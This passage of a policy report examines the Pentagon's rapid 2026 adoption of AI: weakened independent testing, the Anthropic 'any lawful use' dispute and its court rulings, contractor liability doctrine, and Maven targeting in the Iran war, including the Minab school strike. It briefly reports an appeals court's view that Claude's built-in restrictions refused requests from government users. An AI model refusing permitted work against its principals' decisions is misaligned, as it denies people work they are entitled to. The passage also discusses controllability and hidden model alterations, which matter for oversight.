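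Neither of the two legal duties would normally apply to a commercial chatbot, because it is not a major weapons programme. The Pentagon could therefore adopt one for planning attacks without breaking either duty.

### What NSPM-11 says about assurance

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. The new memorandum's four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

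On paper, the assurance pillar is stricter than anything in the January memo. Agencies must make sure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," and must test it rigorously. NSPM-11 defines each word:

- A **reliable** system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- A **robust** system keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including some its designers did not intend.
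- A **steerable** system lets people shape its internal behaviour to pursue the objectives they set.
- A **controllable** system lets people monitor what it does and correct it.

These definitions cover reliability and human control, but not the protection of civilians. The memorandum mentions that AI can help minimise harm to civilians and requires systems to operate within the law, but it sets no further standard for avoiding such harm. Its accountability pillar mostly concerns Americans' privacy and free speech.

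The assurance pillar also requires agencies to prevent companies from disabling or changing a model that American forces depend on, an issue central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A government could meet this requirement and still know very little about how often the model makes mistakes.

Other parts of NSPM-11 required the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by 3 October. Officials also had to plan a test range for national security AI, if Congress provided the money.

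In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to that work. Jordan Kane is a former government adviser, and Hamza Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Their criticism is slightly unfair, because NSPM-11 specifies who must write the test methods, but somebody also has to run the tests. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that neither the independent test office nor the AI office's responsible AI staff can do that.

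They also blame NSPM-11 for requiring new models within a month, but that target comes from the January memo. The published text of NSPM-11 calls for the most advanced models "without delay".

### Fewer independent testers

Hegseth ordered the cuts to the independent test office on 27 May 2025, more than seven months before the AI strategy. He told the office to stop any work that the law did not require or that other offices duplicated. Military Times (2026) reported that the order also ended contractor support within seven days.

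GAO published its review of the cuts in June 2026. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 were filled. The order cut the total to 30. It later rose to 45, but the recovery was uneven, according to GAO's breakdown.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
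|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Cyber testing is nearly back to its old size, but land warfare, the area that produced the M16 and the Sergeant York, still has about a quarter of its old testing posts.

The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had held between 237 and 266 programmes in each of the four years before the cuts. The loss of staff does not explain every removal, since some programmes had finished testing, others had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. Even so, the workload rose from about two programmes per authorised post before the cuts to nearly four after the partial recovery.

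Besides losing posts, the office was left with gaps in expertise. Staff told GAO that they had to oversee weapons outside their specialties, and Military Times names electronic warfare as one of the gaps. They also lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed it. The office lost its senior deputy directors too, whose rank was roughly equivalent to a two-star general's. Without deputies of that rank, testers may find it harder to get a general to listen to bad news.

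Oversight is most limited on the rapid acquisition pathways. In February 2026 the office's list covered 15 of the roughly 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of them. Staff feared that the armed services could use this pathway to avoid operational tests. Military Times notes that the pathway is outside the office's formal mandate, so a service could do that without a waiver.

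GAO found an increased risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, but no confirmed cases. This makes the cuts to the testing office weaker evidence of danger than the M16 or Patriot, whose faults are on record. However, the cuts were only a year old, and weapons usually take much longer than that to reach troops. With fewer testers, the office will also find fewer faults, so its records could show fewer problems even if the weapons got worse.

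Outsiders have lost information too. In August, members of the Armed Services Committees wrote that all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports, where it had recorded its doubts about missile defense, had disappeared from its website by 31 July (Sen. Warren's office, 2026). They added that a law for 2026 requires Hegseth to request enough money for the office to do its job, and argued that he was not doing so. Although the Pentagon cannot waive a legal requirement for independent testing, it can leave very few people to do it.

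Competition is only part of the explanation for the cuts. Hegseth argued that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons and that the changes would save about $300 million a year. The Pentagon told Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had taken part in the internal review. An AI company can also cut its safety staff to save money, so counting every such cut as a result of the AI race would be misleading.

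### Ten AI projects under review

The Pentagon calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "responsible AI". In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how well the approach was working. The Pentagon had 378 AI projects in February, and GAO asked ten parts of the department about one project each. These ten projects included software that recognises targets automatically.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in real operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

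The six projects with known risks may not be the worst, because a team has to look for a risk before it can report one. The four projects whose requirements did not match the tenets are more worrying. Testers check a system against its requirements, so they may never test a safeguard that the requirements leave out. The three officials' uncertainty about monitoring is a similar concern, because AI can become less accurate when conditions change, and someone has to be watching to notice.

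Ten projects out of 378 cannot show how common these problems are. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had started to. It also reports that the Marine Corps could not use the responsible AI tools on classified systems, and that the Air Force could not see enough of the data and algorithms behind its suppliers' models.

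Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon's AI office had filled three of its ten authorised responsible AI posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. According to Bot Mutiny, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

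The council stopped meeting before Trump returned to office and more than a year before the January memo, so the push for speed cannot have started the neglect. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage but had not carried them out by 22 October, NPR found.

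### The case for speed

Hegseth made the case for speed in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops do not have to fight with old equipment. This makes sense when the only risk is wasted money, as when a drone project fails in the workshop. But when officials skip a test, any fault it would have caught stays in the weapon, and the acquisition risk becomes an operational risk.

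The Pentagon had good reason to remove some of the barriers. Before a program can run on a military network, officials have to certify that it is secure, which can take 12 to 18 months. If a company released a new version every two months, as OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026, each one would be six to nine versions out of date by the time the Pentagon approved it. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the strategy, still call many of the barriers that the Pentagon removed "long overdue for removal".

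Delay can also make AI less safe. Newer models are often more reliable than older ones, so a rule that keeps an old model in service for another year may cause mistakes that the new one would have avoided. This is the best argument for the 30-day target. The argument does not hold for every release, as OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shows, so someone has to compare each new model with the one it would replace.

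Kane and Chaudhry suggest a way to do this without bringing back all of the delay. They distinguish between two checks that people often confuse: a security review, which checks whether a program would endanger the network it runs on, and a capability evaluation, which tests whether the program does what its supplier claims, under which conditions, and how it fails. They would make provisional security approval the default for models that change quickly, with continuous monitoring afterwards, but would keep capability evaluation strict and independent. They write that a model whose accuracy has never been measured against a human analyst's "has no business in a targeting cell."

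### Testing software that keeps changing

The traditional testing process is designed for weapons that stay more or less the same once they have passed, which describes an artillery shell much better than an AI model. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, the last two directors of the independent test office before the cuts, argue that the military should test AI as good software companies test their code, checking each change as developers make it.

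Under Schmidt and Guertin's proposal, developers would release small updates and soldiers would try them against AI-generated scenarios. New systems would run alongside proven ones, so that a unit could go back to the old version if the new one failed. Frontline units would become "living testbeds", but always in a controlled and reversible way. This resembles the field experiments in Hegseth's memo, except that Schmidt and Guertin treat testing as what makes quick updates possible.

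Thirty days is plenty of time for some of this work. For example, testers could keep a secret set of 1,000 labelled images. If a model identifies 90 percent of them correctly, its true accuracy on similar images is probably within two percentage points of 90. A computer could run the test overnight and repeat it for every new version of the model.

The same test would be nearly useless for finding rare mistakes. If a model confuses an ambulance with a missile launcher once in 10,000 images, a test of 1,000 images has about a 90 percent chance of missing the mistake. The test also cannot show whether tired officers would notice the model's errors. Testing that requires people, time and realistic exercises, as the Patriot crews' automation bias shows. A sensible policy might allow a model to do office work after the overnight test but bar it from targeting until the exercises were finished.

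Automation is also not ready to replace the people the Pentagon has lost. Schmidt and Guertin note that few projects have used automated methods for true operational testing, and warn that cutting testers first could leave the military without either testers or automated tools. They have an obvious interest in defending their old office, but their main point does not depend on its size, since they wanted to change how it worked as well as fund it.

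Schmidt and Guertin also think that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to use a system whose limits they don't know. The anti-ship Tomahawk gives this idea some support, but Patriot is a counterexample, since its crews trusted it too much. Schmidt and Guertin allow for both reactions, and both are harmful, because without good tests officers may ignore AI that works and rely on faulty systems.

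The Pentagon's rules do not yet support continuous testing well. In December 2025 GAO compared them with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test repeatedly, collect user feedback and try changes on detailed computer models of the product. The rules for software programmes and urgent needs included some of these practices, but the rules for major programmes and the middle tier of acquisition, which together account for most weapons spending, largely did not.

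The companies that GAO studied are fast because they test early and often, which weakens the idea that the Pentagon must choose between the old process and the companies' speed. Hegseth's memo copies the companies' competition and deadlines but does not require early and frequent testing. GAO made 13 recommendations and records that the Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to Sen. Warren's office, the Pentagon had not acted on any of them by August 2026.

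In a separate review of how federal agencies buy AI, GAO also found that Pentagon officials were not prepared to collect lessons from their purchases because department policy did not require it. GAO gives testing requirements in contracts as an example of what they could have learned. A company that ignored its own experience in this way would probably lose customers.

A draft from the House Armed Services Committee for the 2027 defence bill would let the Pentagon set up regional test hubs and would create a central list of the public and private sites it could use. More sites would reduce the wait for a test range, but the Pentagon would still need staff to design the tests and judge the results.

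### What has actually sped up

The first demonstrations of the seven priority projects were due in July 2026. In March, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to test companies' drone swarms in June in a trial called Crucible, part of Swarm Forge. But Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status.

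Major weapons programmes are also still slow. MeriTalk reports, from GAO's 2026 assessment, that several had delayed important milestones or had no new delivery date. Security approvals have not become much faster either. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported getting one in under six months.

The Pentagon has also been late with safety measures, so these delays are not a sign of caution. Congress authorised a protected environment for testing AI, a team to evaluate AI models and a committee to clarify who is accountable for AI. By August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. A late demonstration may allow more testing, but only if the Pentagon has testers with the time and authority to do it.

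Commercial AI models are the exception because buying a finished model is far quicker than building a weapon, and the model does not have to pass through most of the stages at which an independent tester could object. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of companies allowed to supply frontier models to its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not make a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the models. By then, American forces had used a commercial model to help select targets in Iran.

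## The Anthropic dispute: who sets limits on military AI and who pays for failures

Until 2026 the Pentagon relied on one frontier model, Anthropic's Claude, for its classified work. The Pentagon cut Anthropic off after the company refused to let the armed forces use Claude for everything the law allows. The dispute matters for safety because it raised the questions of whether a supplier may limit what a military does with its product and who pays when the product fails.

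### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic gave these customers looser terms than it gave the public, allowing them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence or support cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

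*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of the quarrel and sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the two sides were discussing a new version of Claude for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January, Hegseth's AI strategy memo ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

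Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. His objection to surveillance was partly about reliability too, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered facts about millions of people, which a model could combine into a profile of each person.

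Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept these limits.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause dangerous models. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

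Hegseth threatened to exclude Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", meaning a company through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. His other threat was to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The first threat implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable, and Lin later counted this contradiction against the government.

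Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the armed forces. The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

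Negotiations continued even after Michael signed a memo on 2 March calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

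Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Claude by September. He said that users of the Maven targeting and planning system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say how often any of the three made mistakes.

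### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. They disagreed on almost everything.

| | District court, San Francisco (27 August) | Appeals court, Washington (25 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
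| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, the penalties came first | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to respond |
| Was there a security risk? | The Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything | The Pentagon had "ample support" for thinking so |

They also emphasised different facts. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the two restrictions existed only in the contract. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the appeals court's view that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can train a model to refuse certain requests before delivering it. (In one such case, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic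 worked with the agency to fix the problem.)

By the summer the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model after deployment. It argued instead that the company might secretly alter a model's behaviour before deployment, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. If that is the danger, changing supplier does not remove it. Somebody has to test each model before the armed forces depend on it, and the Pentagon has few people to do that.

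Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

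For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but other agencies may use it. Contractors may also use it for other customers, as MeriTalk explained after similarly split rulings in the spring. The Pentagon may not have fully stopped using Anthropic's models itself. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

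### Should a supplier set the limits?

The Pentagon's position is based on democratic control, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that the president and the Pentagon should control military operations, "not a tech company." The appeals court's majority agreed that the president and the secretary must balance the risks.

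Company limits also raise a practical worry, because a commander who uses models from eight companies could have to interpret eight sets of rules during a battle. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object to it. Still, an officer would not want to learn of such a disagreement in the middle of an operation.

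These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, which Lin said it was free to do, but weaker reasons to punish the first one. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* but accepted that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business."

The appeal to elected government should also take account of Congress, which has not put most of the detailed limits on autonomous weapons into law. Those limits are in Directive 3000.09, a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. Until Congress makes them law, a contract that allows "any lawful use" leaves the Pentagon to set many of its own limits.

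Anthropic has a better case for its restriction on autonomous weapons than for its restriction on surveillance. Its engineers know more than any general about how Claude fails, so their warning about autonomous weapons deserved consideration on technical grounds. How much surveillance a democracy should allow is a political question, on which they have no special authority. Even a technical warning does not have to be a prohibition. If a truck maker tells an army that its truck can carry five tonnes, the army may still load six in an emergency. Anthropic's terms did not allow the military to make that kind of exception.

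### What one powerful buyer does to competition

Economists call a market with one dominant buyer a monopsony. In the race model, safety always lowers a team's score and nobody can change that, but a monopsonist can decide whether safety helps or hurts a supplier. If the Pentagon chooses the supplier that delivers fastest with the fewest conditions, a careful company loses the contract. If it demands low error rates on a secret test of telling friendly vehicles from enemy ones, the same companies will compete to avoid friendly fire.

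So far the Pentagon has used this power mainly to remove suppliers' restrictions and shorten delivery times. There is no public evidence that it has asked for less accurate models, and NSPM-11 calls for rigorous testing. But officials used a blacklist to enforce the lawful-use clause, and they have not enforced any testing requirement nearly as strictly.

The Pentagon's leverage over Anthropic went well beyond its own spending. Their agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, at least twenty times as much, because military contractors would have to stop buying from it. That is Anthropic's own estimate, but other suppliers would have noticed the difference between the contract's value and the potential loss. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply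 Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

The Pentagon's bargaining position strengthened further in May, when the number of suppliers authorised on the most secret networks rose from one to eight. While Claude was the only frontier model there, the Pentagon needed months to replace it, so Anthropic had the leverage to refuse. With eight suppliers, one company's refusal changes very little except which company makes the sale.

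Michael sensibly wanted more suppliers because the leading model changes constantly. He called it a mistake to depend on one company, whatever happened with Anthropic. Having several models can also help safety, because testers can compare their answers and a unit can switch if one is faulty. But each model, and each new version of it, needs its own evaluation.

AI companies are harder to pressure than traditional weapons makers, though, because most of their customers are civilians. A company that builds only fighter aircraft could hardly have refused as Anthropic did. A buyer also has less power when it badly wants something the supplier has. In April, senior White House officials were discussing possible work on Mythos with Anthropic, which they had blacklisted seven weeks earlier.

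Congress could change the terms for every supplier at once. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, October 2026) describes a proposal that would set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but its safety guidance would be voluntary.

### Boyle: why the maker of a military product rarely pays

When a supplier accepts "any lawful use", it gives up control over how the military uses its model. American law may also protect the supplier from much of the cost if that use goes wrong.

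The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia during a 1983 training exercise but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut, and that other equipment blocked the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000.

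An appeals court overturned the award. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court agreed that federal law can protect a contractor from such a suit, and sent the case back for the appeals court to check that it had applied the right test. A supplier is not liable under state law for a defect in the design of military equipment if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
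3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, began with the government's own immunity. People cannot sue the United States over policy choices that the law leaves to officials, and choosing a military design is often such a choice because it trades safety against fighting power. If juries could make manufacturers pay for those choices, manufacturers would raise their prices and the government would pay in the end. The third condition is meant to stop a supplier from protecting itself by keeping quiet about a danger.

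Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that contractors had long lobbied Congress for this protection and that Congress had never granted it.

The protection has an important gap for commercial AI. Scalia gave the example of an official who orders standard helicopters by model number. If their hatches happen to open outwards, the government did not choose that feature, so there is no decision to protect. A frontier model that a company trained for the public and sold to the Pentagon looks rather like a standard helicopter.

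### Feres: why soldiers cannot sue the government

In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled that service members cannot sue the government for injuries from their military service. Congress has since allowed some compensation claims for medical malpractice, but the rule still blocks most negligence suits, including those over decisions to buy or field a weapon.

Suppose an Army unit abroad uses a program that searches drone video for targets. The program labels an American armoured vehicle as an enemy missile launcher, an officer approves the strike, and two soldiers and a local farmer die.

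| Claim | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' families against the government | Fails | The *Feres* rule |
| Soldiers' families against a supplier that built the program to military specifications | Probably fails | *Boyle*, if the supplier met all three conditions |
| Soldiers' families against the maker of a standard commercial model inside the program | Uncertain | *Boyle* may not apply, but the maker could argue that nobody can sue over combat |
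| Farmer's family against the government | Fails | The law excludes claims that arise from combat or in foreign countries |
| A supplier that paid damages, against the government | Usually fails | The Supreme Court extended *Feres* to such claims in 1977 |
| Government against a supplier | Possible | Breach of contract, or fraud if the supplier lied about its tests |

The families would also have trouble proving what went wrong. One company may have built the program and another the model inside it, and each could blame the other or the officer. The video and the software's records would probably be classified, and the government can ask a court to keep such evidence secret even if that ends the case.

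A supplier that warned the Pentagon in writing that its model confuses vehicles in bad light, and then sold the model for any lawful use, would have come close to meeting the third condition of *Boyle*. The risk would pass to the Pentagon, which the soldiers cannot sue. *Boyle* therefore gives suppliers a reason to send warnings like Amodei's emails about autonomous warfare. But if Lin was right about the Pentagon's motives, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for repeating that warning in public, which may make other suppliers more careful about what they say.

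When a service member dies on active duty, the government pays the family $100,000, and life insurance can add as much as $500,000. These sums are the same whether the Army tested the program for two years or not at all, so they give officials no financial reason to test it.

The victims of Iran Air Flight 655 were in a similar position to the farmer. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected their families' claims against both the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In a later settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims. Taxpayers paid this money, rather than the Navy's commanders or the companies.

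### How this compares with a consumer chatbot

The makers of consumer AI products have no comparable legal protection. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product, which allowed her to sue over defects in its design. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026.

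*Raine v. OpenAI* is closer to this report's question. The parents of a 16-year-old filed the suit in August 2025 after his suicide, alleging that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch before a competing Google product. OpenAI denies that it caused the death. The suit shows how a consumer's family can seek damages over shortened testing, with a right to demand internal documents. A soldier's family would struggle to bring a similar claim against officials who shortened a test.

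The companies changed their products while these suits were under way. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Bad publicity and pressure from politicians probably also contributed, so the changes are only suggestive evidence that liability works.

Liability also did not stop OpenAI from cutting its testing times in 2025, even though lawsuits were predictable. Suits take years, the family has to prove that the product caused the harm, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to settle. Liability raises the cost of carelessness, but a company in a close race may decide to accept that cost.

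### Does weak liability mean weak safety?

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, found that security flaws do defence contractors little harm in the market. This supports the pessimists, because it suggests that the threat of losing customers does not make up for soldiers' inability to sue. One likely reason is that the Pentagon often has no other supplier, or would need years to switch.

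However, the finding is about security, and a buyer may not notice a security flaw until an enemy exploits it, whereas troops notice immediately when a gun jams. Frontier models may also be easier to replace than aircraft, as the move away from Claude showed. The Pentagon could therefore drop an unreliable supplier more easily, although so far it has dropped one for refusing its demands.

Contracts can partly replace lawsuits as a way to hold suppliers responsible for failures. The Pentagon can refuse delivery, withhold payment or make the supplier fix a fault at its own expense. But these penalties apply only to requirements set in the contract, and Ford's warranty on the Sergeant York did not cover performance in combat. An AI contract would have the same gap if it set no limit on how often the model may mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one.

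Suppliers that lie face much harsher penalties. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly cheats it. Individuals can also go to prison. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state, spent decades falsifying strength tests on steel for Navy submarines. A judge sentenced her to two and a half years in 2022, and her employer had already paid $10.9 million. These penalties give suppliers a strong reason to report test results honestly, but not to run tests that nobody requested.

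Militaries mostly discipline the people who operate a system. The commander of the USS John S. McCain pleaded guilty at a court-martial to dereliction of duty after the 2017 collision, though investigators had also blamed the ship's controls. In 1994 two American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. The Air Force court-martialled one officer, a crew member on a radar aircraft that was supposed to be tracking the helicopters, and the court acquitted him. The officer who approves a target may therefore have good reason to check what the software recommends, while the official who bought the software is less likely to be punished if it fails.

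The remaining pressure is the loss of a military's own troops, which can prompt changes faster than any lawsuit. The Air Force restricted Patriot within days of the 2003 shootdowns. But the same pressure failed for years with the M16, whose users had no say in what the Army bought. In the example of the armoured vehicle, the Army would know at once whom it had killed, and commanders would probably stop using the program until someone explained the mistake. If the program had picked out only the farmer's truck, his family could not sue, the supplier might not have broken its contract, and the Army might go on believing that it had destroyed a missile launcher.

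## The 2026 Iran campaign: AI targeting and what secrecy hides

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. American military records still listed the building as part of a naval base, and the Pentagon's main targeting software had reportedly recommended it for attack. An investigator submitted a first report in April, but the Pentagon had not published it by late October. Outsiders therefore know about the mistake in some detail, but not how much AI contributed to it.

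### How Maven turns data into targets

Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. At the time, intelligence analysts often spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video, so engineers built image-recognition models to alert them when something of interest appeared. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee that better recognition was not enough, because analysts were still switching between eight separate screens. The engineers therefore built the rest of the workflow around the models.

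Stanley described the result at a Palantir conference in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Together with later news reports, his account suggests roughly these steps:

1. Maven gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and existing intelligence records.
2. It combines them into a single picture of the battlefield and recommends sites to attack.
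3. It identifies the unit best placed to strike each target and suggests a direction of attack and a weapon.
4. An officer decides whether to strike.

Claude, the Anthropic language model at the centre of the supplier dispute, is also used in Maven, but accounts of its use differ. A source told The Independent that Claude helps staff process large numbers of intelligence reports and does not decide what to strike. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" targets. The two accounts may describe the same use. Even if Claude does not choose targets, its summaries affect which sites look worth attacking, and leaving out one sentence can mislead an officer.

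Few figures on Maven's accuracy are public. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Maven may well have improved since then. But these figures measure how well it recognises objects in images, and the mistake at Minab was about what a building was used for.

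### Which numbers are official

The figure of about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours comes from news reports. Just Security, a law and policy website, describes it as ten times what the military could process before Maven. The 13,000 figure is official. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets." Kane and Chaudhry, citing Pentagon data, give 13,000 as the total number of strikes in Operation Epic Fury, the 38-day campaign. That averages about 340 a day.

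Because the two numbers match, Stanley seems to have credited the software with a part in every strike. But "enabled" could mean that Maven proposed the target, or only that an officer looked at it on Maven's map, so the figure is not evidence that AI chose 13,000 targets.

The pace does not show how carefully people checked the targets either. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 100 officers working around the clock could have given each target more than two hours of one officer's attention, and ten officers could have given it about 14 minutes. Stanley reported that the software had cut some targeting work "from days into seconds", but he did not say how many people checked the targets and gave no figure for mistakes.

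Attacking faster can lead to more mistakes even if each target is no more likely to be wrong. If one record in a hundred is wrong, a force that attacks 100 targets on the first day will make about one mistake, and a force that attacks 1,000 will make about ten.

### What happened at Minab

The school building was once part of a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Just Security, citing a New York Times investigation, it was separated from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. A new fence divided the two, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. The school had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. By February 2026 its use as a school was visible in public satellite images, but the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still coded it as part of the military installation.

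Other safeguards failed too. In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school.

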